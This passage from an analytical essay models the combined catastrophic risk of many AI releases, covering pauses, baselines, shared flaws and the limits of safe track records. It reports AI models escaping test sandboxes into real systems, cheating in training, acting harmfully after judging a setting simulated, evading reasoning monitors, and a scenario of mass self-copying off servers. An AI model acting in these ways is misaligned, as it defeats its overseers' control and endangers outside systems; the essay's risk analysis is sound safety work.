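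The last row shows a higher total risk for releasing the same 300 models more slowly because it covers 20 years, while the other rows cover ten. If companies released all 300 models in the first ten years and people kept using them for another ten at the same monthly risk, the 20-year total would also be 7.5%. Finishing the releases sooner lowers the total only if the monthly risk falls afterwards.

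### Gan's model of state and step risk

The economist Li Gan separates the two risks in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the paper that models a monthly cap like the AI Futures Project's 1%. The hazard rate in Gan's model is

hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S).

F is the capability of the most advanced AI. The state risk, h(F), is the hazard per month of operating an AI with that capability. The step risk, k(F), is the hazard per unit of capability gained, so multiplying it by the capability gained per month gives a hazard per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both risks in the same proportion, so that adding 0.693 to S halves them.

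The number of releases doesn't appear in the equation, so ten small updates together have the same step risk as one large update that makes the same progress. If Gan is right, skipping half of the 300 releases would reduce the step risk only if AI also ended up less capable.

If safety knowledge doesn't grow and companies take twice as long to pass through each level of capability, the state risk doubles and the step risk stays the same. A steady slowdown therefore raises the total risk of reaching a given capability, unless people use the extra time to make AI safer. During a complete pause there is no step risk, but the state risk continues.

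### What a year of safety research could achieve

Gan applies the equation to the AI Futures Project's example of an 18-month takeoff with a 75% chance of AI takeover at full speed. These inputs are the group's judgments, not measurements, and Gan says the results show only what those judgments imply. Other forecasters put the risk much lower.

Gan also assumed that, at full speed, half of the hazard is state risk and half is step risk, that three quarters of the total hazard comes in the last three months, and that computing power doubles every six months. To estimate how much safety research helps, Gan worked backwards from the group's guess of a 40% risk under regulation. Treating the regulation as a 12-month pause at the start, Gan found that a month of safety research at the usual effort would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard.

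In the plan Gan studies most closely, a company stops making its AI more capable for a year and puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, a year late. Because computing power has quadrupled by then, development needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest goes to safety research.

The risk of catastrophe over the resulting 30 months is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers get no service in that time, so they lose all the value they would have received over the first two years and 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

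The plan leaves an 8% risk if the productivity of safety research is only 69% of the fitted figure, so that a month at the usual effort removes about 5.8% of later hazard. That is the lowest productivity at which the plan keeps monthly risk under Gan's ceiling of about 1.6% per company. At the fitted productivity, the plan leaves a 2% risk. A version with 7.5 months of pure safety research leaves an 8% risk at the fitted productivity, but customers lose less service (4.1% of five years' worth).

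The plan also depends on early safety research remaining useful for much more capable AI. If half of the knowledge stopped being useful, safety research would have to be about 7% more productive than the fitted figure for the plan to stay under the ceiling. The split between state and step risk makes less difference. If all of the hazard were state risk, the plan would need 68% of the fitted productivity instead of 69%.

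Two other assumptions favour the plan. One is that Gan's main scenario counts no danger after AI outperforms top experts, so the 8% excludes any state risk from then on. The other is that computing power keeps growing whatever the company does, though a company with no customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for that computing power.

### When slowing down backfires

On Gan's assumptions, slowing down lowers the risk unless safety research achieves almost nothing. Gan considers a rule that limits capability research to 7.7% of computing power and reserves 25% for safety research, which stretches the scenario's 18 months to 30. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, to about 80%. But if safety research has even a quarter of the fitted productivity, the rule lowers the risk by about 15 points.

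A cap on monthly risk works less well when safety research is less productive. If its productivity is a quarter of the fitted value, a company has to slow down so much to stay under Gan's cap that development takes more than four extra years. Total risk ends up 20 points higher than at full speed because the slower schedule has far more months, even though each one is safer than the months near the end of the fast schedule.

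Whether a pause helps also depends on its timing. A month's pause at the start of the scenario reduces cumulative hazard by about 0.117, because the current AI is fairly safe and nearly all of the danger lies ahead. By month 16, a pause with the usual safety effort does more harm than good, because the AI in use is already dangerous and little development remains that new safety knowledge could make safer.

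Computing power can also build up during a pause, which lets a company develop AI faster afterwards and spend less time at each dangerous level. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points for this reason, even if nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. These results assume that the danger of each step doesn't depend on how fast the company takes it. If rushing makes a step more dangerous, catching up afterwards could add more risk than the pause removes.

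Companies could also reduce the risk without changing their schedule. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while development continues at full speed. If customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services over the 18 months, the risk falls from 75% to 51%. If the risk without this shift is 25% rather than 75%, it falls to 14%. Counting releases or months would not show this improvement, because neither number changes.

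### Can faster progress be safer?

Economists have made a broader version of the argument that time spent at a dangerous level of technology adds risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress typically lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In their simplest model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology.

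For example, suppose society spends ten years at a level with a hazard rate of 0.1% a year, then ten years at a level with 1% a year, and is safe after that. The cumulative hazard is 0.11, so the risk is 10.4%. If progress were twice as fast, society would spend five years at each level and the risk would be 5.4%.

Faster progress would also bring the whole dangerous period into the first decade, raising that decade's risk from 1.0% to 5.4%. A ten-year total would therefore make faster progress look worse, even though faster progress halves the long-run risk. The ten-year totals for AI releases have the same limitation, because they leave out any risk after the tenth year.

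Stopping progress would be the worst choice in this model, because the hazard rate would never fall to zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returned the world to its condition in 1924. The risk might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If technology never becomes safe enough, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so going faster doesn't raise the long-run risk.

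This model gives no reason to expect that technology will become safe. To argue that it will, Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a version of Aschenbrenner's earlier argument that richer societies spend more on safety. Faster growth makes societies rich sooner, and the prospect of a richer future also makes it worth spending more on safety today.

The argument is weaker for step risk. If progress consists of a series of dangerous experiments, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, and stopping before the later ones lowers it. If running many experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, faster progress raises the risk. According to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), there can then be a safest speed, which is above zero as long as there is any state risk. In the abstract of a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say the safest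 rate of growth "may easily be high".

This doesn't mean that companies should release AI models faster, because the simple argument applies only when everything that affects the risk speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that after t years they have cut the hazard rate to 1/(1 + t)² of what it would otherwise be. If the danger from technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard never exceeds 2, which leaves a 13.5% chance of permanent survival. If the danger grows as (1 + t)^1.5 instead, the cumulative hazard grows without limit and catastrophe is eventually certain.

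AI companies could create a similar problem by speeding up capability research while safety research continues at its old pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that speeding up protective technologies and discouraging dangerous ones may reduce risk more than changing the pace of everything.

Bostrom thought the state risks of living without advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of creating it, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to his book. If he was right, hurrying gains little, and even a small improvement in the safety of the transition could justify a delay. If the state risks are high, perhaps because dangerous AI is already in wide use, delay is more dangerous.

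### Counting the same danger twice

State risk can also be overcounted when a new model replaces an old one. Suppose a company keeps one model in use at a time, at a risk of 0.02% a month, and replaces it every four months. The total risk is about 0.24% a year. An assessor who counted a full year of use for each of the year's three models would get 0.72%, three times the correct figure.

The risks from different models can overlap even if the old models stay available. Suppose one terrorist group will attempt a single attack, using whichever model helps it most, with a 1% chance of success. If ten equally helpful models are available, the risk is still 1%, because there is only one attempt. Treating the models as ten separate 1% risks would wrongly give 9.6%.

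In practice, another dangerous model usually adds some risk. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), considers a company that weakens its safeguards because a competitor's equally capable model already has weak ones. This would avoid increasing misuse only if criminals knew about the competitor's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using the two together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. For example, a criminal might know only about the company's more famous model and succeed only once its safeguards are weaker.

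The overlap is probably smaller for other dangers. Harm from bad medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second faulty model adds to the harm if it reaches new users. Williams and colleagues suggest that a second model with a 1% chance of loss of control could double the risk, and that escaped models might make each other more dangerous by exchanging code. Adding up each model's full risk is therefore a better approximation for loss of control than for misuse by a few groups that would choose one model anyway.

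### Small increases that add up

An assessor can avoid double counting by measuring only how much each model adds to the danger from existing ones. But if a company judges its releases this way, the total danger can climb unnoticed (the "boiling frog" problem).

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper on how companies report the risk that a model adds, compares two baselines for measuring that risk. A "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only 2023-level technology. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper warns that measuring each new model against a post-AI baseline can let small risks add up over many releases.

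For example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic biological attack is 1% a year without AI, and each new model raises it by half a percentage point. A company may release any model that leaves the risk no more than one point above a baseline. If the baseline includes the risk from earlier models (a post-AI baseline), every model passes, and after 20 of them the risk is 11% a year. The third model fails if the baseline is the 1% risk without AI (a pre-AI baseline), because the total increase is then 1.5 points.

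If companies released two such models at the start of each year, the chance of at least one attack over ten years would be 49%, compared with 9.6% without AI.

However, adding up the models' contributions against a pre-AI baseline counts the earlier models' contributions again with each release. The 20 increases would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 and so on up to 10 points, which add up to 105 points, although the real increase is 10. Adding up risks therefore requires each model's increase over existing models. Comparing the world as it is with the world before AI is still the right way to decide whether the risk has become too high.

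Companies don't use either baseline consistently. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework allowed it to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to judge that relaxing them didn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor.

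There is a reasonable case for such a rule. If a dangerous model is already freely available, strict safeguards on a similar one may drive away a company's customers without making anyone much safer. But the company has to know how capable the competitor's model is and how well its safeguards work, and both are hard to judge from outside. The least careful developer can also set the standard for everyone. Williams and colleagues point out that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it weaken its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

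The problem gets worse if companies include in the comparison models they expect competitors to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then act recklessly because it expects the others to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises against comparing a new model with every available model, because some widely available ones already lack adequate safeguards. It suggests comparing the new model with standard tools, such as internet searches, instead.

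The increase can also look small because the existing risk is very high. If other developers' models carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, a new model with an independent 20% risk adds only four percentage points, because it matters only in the 20% of cases where the others cause no catastrophe. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* dismisses judging a model by the risk it adds as an excuse to keep building dangerous AI. Four points is the correct figure for the added risk, but the new model's developer is still taking a 20% risk of causing a catastrophe.

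*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers specify which baseline they use, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company can specify its baseline on its own, but the combined risk is harder to track because even a company-wide risk report leaves out competitors' models.

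## What changes when the releases are linked or their risk is unknown?

The combined risk from all companies' models depends on how risky each model is and on whether the models would fail in the same circumstances. Risk figures that come from studying each model by itself therefore aren't enough to calculate the combined risk, even if every figure is accurate.

### Limits that hold whatever the links

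The combined risk is at least the largest single risk, because the series includes the riskiest release. It is at most the sum of all the risks, and it equals that sum if no two releases could both fail. For 300 releases at 0.1% each, the combined risk is therefore between 0.1% and 30%. If the releases are independent, it is 25.9%, close to the top of the range. The work of the nineteenth-century logician George Boole implied both limits, and the mathematician Maurice Fréchet later derived them explicitly.

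Shared flaws push the total risk towards the bottom of its possible range. Suppose all 300 models rely on the same safeguard, and there is a 0.1% chance that it has a flaw that would make all of them cause a catastrophe. If nothing else can go wrong, the risk is 0.1% both for each model and for the whole series.

The total falls this much only if the models share almost all of their risk. If half of each model's risk comes from the common safeguard and half from its own faults, the total is 14%. If nine tenths is shared, the total is 3.0%, still 30 times the risk of a single model.

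The total reaches the top of the range when one failure rules out all the others. For example, there might be a 30% chance that a spy has tampered with exactly one of the 300 models, and each is equally likely to be the target. Each model then has a 0.1% risk, but the total is 30%. Shared flaws are probably more common than links of this kind, because AI companies use similar training methods and safeguards.

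Shared causes have already led to smaller failures. In September 2026 Anthropic described incidents in which four Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The same partner had built all the tests, and each was misconfigured so that the model had internet access, although it had been told it did not. Counting these as four independent failures would overstate the number of separate faults, because Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all of them.

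A shared flaw makes it less likely that any catastrophe happens, but it can lead to many of them. In every version of the 300-release example, the average number of catastrophes is 0.3 if companies keep releasing models after each one. With the shared safeguard, this average comes from a 0.1% chance of 300 catastrophes. If each catastrophe would cost a billion dollars, the expected loss is $300 million whether or not the models are linked. Human extinction can happen only once, so a shared flaw carries less risk of extinction than 300 separate ones.

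A regulator who doesn't know how the models are linked can safely use the sum of their individual risks, since the total risk can't exceed it, but the resulting limit on each model may be much too strict. Under a 1% ceiling on the total risk from 300 releases, models that could fail only through one shared flaw could each have a 1% risk, instead of the 1 in 30,000 that the sum allows. But a regulator would need very good evidence about how models fail before relaxing the limit for that reason.

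The sum is safe only if the individual figures are right. If every assessor uses the same faulty method and puts each model's risk at 0.1% when it is really 1%, the sum is 30%, but the true total is 95% if the releases are independent.

### Not knowing the risk is itself a link

Suppose the risk is either 2% for every release or zero for every release, and the two cases are equally likely. The average risk is 1%, which is the right figure for the first release. Putting 1% into the formula for equally risky releases gives a total risk of 63% over 100 releases.

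If 100 releases all carry the same risk, and that risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero, the overall chance of at least one catastrophe is 43.4%. This is the average of the chance at 2% risk, which is 86.7%, and the chance at zero risk, which is zero.

The releases are linked even though no model affects any other. A catastrophe from the first release would prove that the risk is 2% and double the estimate for the next release. A safe first release would make the harmless case slightly more likely.

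| Releases | Total using the 1% average | True total | Risk of the next release if all were safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.99% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% | 0.90% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 31.8% | 0.53% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 43.4% | 0.23% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 49.9% | 0.005% |

Using the average risk per release overstates the total risk because 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is a concave function of p, so it rises more slowly as p grows. Over 100 releases, raising the risk per release from 1% to 2% adds only 23 percentage points to the total, because many of the extra failures occur in futures that already contain a catastrophe. Lowering it from 1% to zero removes 63 points. An even chance of either change therefore lowers the expected total, as does any other uncertainty around the same average if all the releases share the rate.

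The average risk gives the right total when the uncertainty is separate for each release. If each model independently had an even chance of carrying a 2% risk of catastrophe or none, the average risk would be 1% per release, and the chance of at least one catastrophe over 100 releases would be 63%. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the doubt is about one model, such as whether its developer tested it properly, or about all of them, such as whether current safety training works.

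Using the most likely rate instead of the average can cause the opposite error and understate the total risk. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% per release and a 10% chance that it is 1%. Over 300 releases, the most likely rate gives a total of 3.0% and the average rate gives 27.9%. The correct total is 12.2%, which is the average of the totals for the two cases, weighted by their probabilities. More than three quarters of it comes from the unlikely 1% case.

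### Weitzman's result on discount rates

Economists faced the same problem when valuing benefits in the distant future. They usually reduce a future benefit by a fixed percentage, the discount rate, for each year of waiting, much as a constant hazard rate reduces the chance of survival. But nobody knows what the right rate will be centuries from now. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argued for averaging the discount factors (what a future dollar is worth today) rather than the rates.

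Discounting at the average rate can give a very different value from averaging the values at each possible rate. Suppose a benefit of $1 million arrives in 200 years, and the discount rate is equally likely to be 2% or 6%. At the average rate of 4%, the benefit is worth about $335 today. It is worth about $18,300 at 2% and about $6 at 6%, so the correct value is the average of those two, roughly $9,160.

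Almost all of that value comes from the low-rate case, because compounding has reduced the value in the other case to almost nothing. Weitzman proved that the effective rate starts at the average and falls over time towards the lowest possible rate. In the AI example, the lowest possible rate is zero, and the last column of the table falls towards it. Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, according to Freeman, Groom and Pizer.

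Weitzman's effective rate is a weighted average. If scenario j has probability pⱼ and a constant rate rⱼ, its weight after t years is

pⱼe^(−rⱼt) ÷ Σ pᵢe^(−rᵢt).

If the rates are hazard rates, this is also Bayes' rule for the probability of scenario j after t years without a catastrophe. Weitzman also showed that the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the rates under these weights. In the AI example, the variance starts at 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001, so the first safe release should lower the estimated risk by about 0.01 percentage points, which matches the drop from 1% to 0.99%.

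The long-run risk depends heavily on how likely very low rates are. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), a machine learning paper, cites a result by Sozou for a hazard rate that could be anything above zero, with higher rates exponentially less likely. If the average rate is k, the chance of surviving for a time t is 1 ÷ (1 + kt). With an average of 1% per release, the chance of surviving is 50% after 100 releases and 25% after 300. In the two-rate example, which has the same average, it is 57% after 100 releases and 50% after 300. Catastrophe is eventually certain under Sozou's assumption, while the two-rate example leaves a 50% chance that it never happens.

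### What 100 safe releases show

We can treat the two-rate example as 10,000 equally likely futures, 5,000 with a 2% risk per release and 5,000 with no risk. After 100 releases, about 663 of the dangerous futures have had no catastrophe, along with all 5,000 harmless ones. Someone who has seen 100 safe releases must be in one of these 5,663 futures, so the chance of being in a dangerous one has dropped from 50% to about 11.7%. The risk of the next release is 2% of 11.7%, or about 0.23%.

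The models haven't become safer. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy (2026)*, a paper on death rates, describes the same effect in populations. A group's death rate can fall with age even if no individual's risk does, because the people at highest risk tend to die first. We can't distinguish this from a real decline in each person's risk using only the group's survival figures. Similarly, 100 safe releases could mean that models are getting safer or that they were harmless all along.

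The conclusion also depends on the starting odds. Someone who was 90% sure of the dangerous case would still give it a 54% chance after 100 safe releases, and would put the risk of the next one at 1.1%. A safe record is even weaker evidence when the possible risks are small. If the two equally likely rates are 0.1% and 0.01%, 100 safe releases lower the chance that the higher one is correct only from 50% to 48%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the record can never contain a failure, because no one would survive to record it.

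### When later models are more capable

The update to 0.23% assumes that the next model is no more dangerous than the previous 100. Suppose instead that the 2% risk applies only to models able to carry out a major cyberattack alone, and that none of the first 100 could do so. They would have been safe in either case, so their record is no evidence of which case is true. The first model with that ability has a 1% risk, more than four times the 0.23% that the record seems to support. The total risk for 100 such models is still 43%.

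The risk could also grow gradually. Suppose the dangerous and harmless cases are still equally likely at the start, but in the dangerous case the risk starts at 0.02% and rises by about 4.7% with each release, reaching 2% at the 101st. After 100 safe releases, the chance of the dangerous case has fallen from 50% to 40%. But the estimated risk per release has risen from 0.01% for the first to 0.79% for the next, because the risk in the dangerous case grew much faster than the safe record reduced the chance of that case.

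OpenAI and Anthropic have both described risks that grow with capability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that developing and testing models internally becomes riskier as the models become more capable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by early April the company's exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences.

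However, more capable models don't always behave worse. When Anthropic recreated part of the cybersecurity incidents in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that every release is more dangerous than the last, since a newer model may be able to do more harm but be less inclined to do it.

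### Warnings and responses

The calculations so far leave out how people react. Clymer and colleagues object to the short formula because developers notice failed attempts and respond. Their objection concerns AI systems run by one developer, which can change or withdraw them all at once. It is weaker for releases by different companies, because a warning at one company helps the others only if they hear about it and act on it.

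A response to a near miss could still greatly reduce the total risk. In the earlier example of 300 releases with a 0.1% risk each, each release might also have a 1% chance of a near miss that people notice. If the whole industry responded to the first near miss by making all later releases ten times safer, the total risk would fall from 25.9% to 10.7%. Most of the remaining risk would come from releases before that near miss.

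If the response only halves the later risk, the total risk is 17.9%. If noticeable near misses are as rare as catastrophes, at 0.1% per release, even the tenfold reduction in later risk leaves a total of 22.9%. So the objection is strong only when dangers usually give a warning first and people respond effectively.

A near miss is also evidence that the models are more dangerous than estimated. Suppose near misses can happen only in the dangerous case of the two-rate example. After 100 safe releases, the estimated risk of the next release is 0.23%, but a single near miss would raise it to 2%. Developers would then have to make their models more than eight times safer to return to the earlier estimate.

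Some catastrophes may leave no time to respond. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many AI systems misbehave at once, for example by launching cyberattacks to copy themselves off the company's servers. If only one system misbehaved, the developer would have a chance to tighten controls. Shutting systems down could also do serious damage if hospitals or power grids depended on them.

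### How developers responded in 2025 and 2026

Evidence from actual incidents is mixed. In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access.

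It later stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In mid-August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring, which it estimates uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

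OpenAI's disclosure also served as a warning to a competitor. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after the disclosure and found that Claude models had broken into real systems too. Anthropic then paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its higher-risk reinforcement learning. It also added software that blocks attempts to escape a test before models can carry them out.

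But Anthropic had missed earlier warnings. One of its four incidents happened in January 2026, but the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, overlooked it, and the company found it only in August. Anthropic released at least eight Claude models between January and August. Its audits before release hadn't shown signs of such serious misbehaviour either. When Anthropic later tried some of its new monitoring tools on the incidents, the ones that review a model's written reasoning after the fact missed the most worrying case, because they treated the target as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning.

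Even when developers notice a problem, their fixes may not keep up. Anthropic discovered only late in training that Claude Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, tended to cheat, and it then started building tools to catch cheating during training. By spring 2026 the company was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. Some flawed tasks still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. Anthropic suspects that such flaws contributed to the incidents.

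The improvement from 80% to 30% in Anthropic's simulation isn't clear evidence that responding to the incidents worked. Opus 5 came out on 24 July, one day after the company began its review, so its better behaviour must have come from earlier work. Anthropic thinks changes to its training are responsible but hasn't established the cause.

In Clymer and colleagues' extreme example, the response is to withdraw all AI systems. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI came close to doing this. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that by 1 September, Anthropic had resumed most of the work it had paused, and neither company was stopping development. Anthropic released two models that day, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. The companies' responses may have made each release less risky, but they did little to reduce the number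 of releases.

At the end of November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said the delay wasn't a response to any specific incident (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Unlike a policy of waiting for a near miss, precautions like this can reduce the risk of a catastrophe that comes without warning.

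## Can anyone show that a release meets so small a limit?

Delaying a model to improve its security may make it safer, but a regulator would also need to know whether it is safe enough. A 1% limit on the total risk from 300 releases allows each one a risk of about 1 in 29,900. There have been far too few releases for their record to show that a model meets such a limit.

### What a safe record can show

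Suppose that n releases carry the same risk p and none causes a catastrophe. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p rises. Statisticians commonly rule out any p that would make the record less than 5% likely. The highest p that remains satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the upper bound is

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the "rule of three", which Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) explained to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If a treatment has harmed none of its first 100 patients, it could still harm as many as 3% of patients in the long run.

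A hundred safe releases therefore show only that the risk per release is probably below about 3%. Even if we count all 45 models listed earlier for the year to November 2026 as safe, the upper bound on the risk per release from that year is 6.4%. Lowering the bound to 1 in 29,900 would take about 89,600 safe releases, or about 3,000 years at 30 releases a year. Even at 50% confidence instead of 95%, it would take about 20,700 safe releases.

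The bound is not an estimate of the risk. We would expect a hundred safe releases if the risk per release were one in a billion, but they would also be fairly likely (37%) if it were 1%.

### The same limit in software engineering

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to depend on software, and two NASA researchers examined it in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993). The aviation standard allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, demonstrating that software meets this standard would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 342,000 years on one computer and 34 years on 10,000 computers running at once.

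Redundancy doesn't solve the problem, because someone has to show that the redundant programs fail independently. If three programs each fail in one hour out of 1,000, and do so independently, all three fail together only once in a billion hours. But Butler and Finelli pointed out that showing independence takes as much testing as showing that a single program is reliable enough. Knight and Leveson had tested for independence in 1986, using 27 programs that different people wrote to the same specification. More than one program failed in 1,255 of a million tests, far more than if the failures had been independent. Layers of AI safeguards raise the same difficulty. Three filters that each miss 1% of attacks would together miss one in a million if their misses were independent, but they would miss at least one in 1,000 if that many attacks got past all three for the same reason.

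Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no view about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For AI releases, if every value of p is equally likely at the start, then after n safe releases the chance that the next m are all safe is (n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1). After 100 safe releases, the chance that the next 200 are all safe is 34%.

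That starting point is too pessimistic for AI, since it treats a 50% risk per release as being as plausible as a 0.1% risk. A more optimistic starting point would give a better result, but most of the confidence in that result would come from the starting assumption, which needs its own evidence.

A company can also test one model millions of times before releasing it, but people will use it far more often than that. Suppose users have a billion conversations with a model, any of which could lead to a catastrophe. To keep the model's total risk below 1 in 29,900, the risk per conversation has to be below about 1 in 30 trillion. The company would need about 90 trillion safe test conversations to show this using the rule of three.

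Testers can do much better than this by making their tests harsher than ordinary use, for example by attacking a model's safeguards. They may learn as much from one such test as from millions of ordinary conversations. But this holds only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

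### Can survivors learn from having survived?

Nobody would survive to record a human extinction, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic Shadow* that gaps of this kind can make history look safer than it was. (The word "anthropic" refers here to the way our own existence limits what we can observe, and has nothing to do with the company.)

Suppose 1,000 planets have intelligent life or its ancestors. Over a long period, giant asteroids hit 10% of them, and one in ten of the planets hit still has intelligent life at the end. That leaves 900 planets with no impact and 10 that survived one. Scientists on these 910 planets would find a past impact on only 1.1% of them, about a ninth of the true rate. In general, if an event has probability P and observers survive it with probability Q, the share of remaining observers who find the event in their past is PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

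When Q is zero, survivors always find a clean record, whatever the true risk. Some people conclude that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from such a record. Take the earlier example, where the risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. By ordinary reasoning, a hundred safe releases lower the estimated risk of the next one to 0.23%, but the estimate would stay at 1% if survival were no evidence.

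Christopher King and Jessica Taylor rejected this conclusion in essays on the forum LessWrong in 2023. King argued that it is inconsistent over time. Someone deciding before the releases what to believe afterward would choose to treat survival as evidence of safety, because safe worlds make up a larger share of the worlds where anyone survives to act on that decision. Taylor argued that anyone following the standard rules for reasoning about one's place among observers would also treat survival as evidence. The philosopher John Leslie had earlier described a prisoner who faces a firing squad and finds that every marksman has missed. The prisoner couldn't have observed anything else, but should still suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose.

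The critics are right about AI releases, because the people judging the record were already alive when the releases began and could have died in a catastrophe. The shadow is a more serious problem for events that happened long before people existed. The dispute matters little for a limit of 1 in 29,900, because 100 safe releases are far too few to show that a release meets it, even if they all count fully as evidence. The dispute doesn't arise for catastrophes that leave survivors, such as the 50-death incidents in California's law.

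### When the argument is wrong

Engineers calculate the risk that a bridge will collapse from the strength of its materials and the loads they expect, without building 90,000 bridges and counting how many fall down. An AI developer can similarly argue that a model lacks an ability that a catastrophe would require, or that safeguards would stop it in time. If such an argument is correct, it can support a much lower risk estimate than any track record could.

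Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010) showed in *Probing the Improbable* how much depends on that condition. If A means that the argument is sound, the risk of a catastrophe X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

A risk assessment usually gives only P(X | A), the risk if its reasoning is sound. When that figure is tiny, nearly all of the total risk can come from the possibility that the reasoning is flawed.

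They applied this to fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. Serious experts do make such mistakes. The designers of Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb tested in 1954, expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would stay inert.

Suppose a developer argues that a model's risk is one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1%. The total risk is 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about 0.0101%. That is about 1 in 9,900, roughly a hundred times the developer's figure and three times the limit. Lowering the developer's figure further would hardly change the total.

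| Chance that the argument is wrong | Total if the risk is then 10% | Total if it is then 1% | Total if it is then 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 91,000 | 1 in 500,000 |

A release can still meet the limit when the main argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, if the risk in that case is below about 0.32%. So the developer needs some reason to think the model is fairly safe even if the main argument fails.

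A second argument can supply that reason if the same mistake wouldn't make both arguments wrong. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10,000. Even if the risk were 10% when both are wrong, that would add only 1 in 100,000 to the total risk.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports are the most detailed public attempt to make such arguments for a whole company. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a report every three to six months, covering all publicly deployed models and internal models that could pose significant extra risks. Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, but the policy sets no maximum probability.

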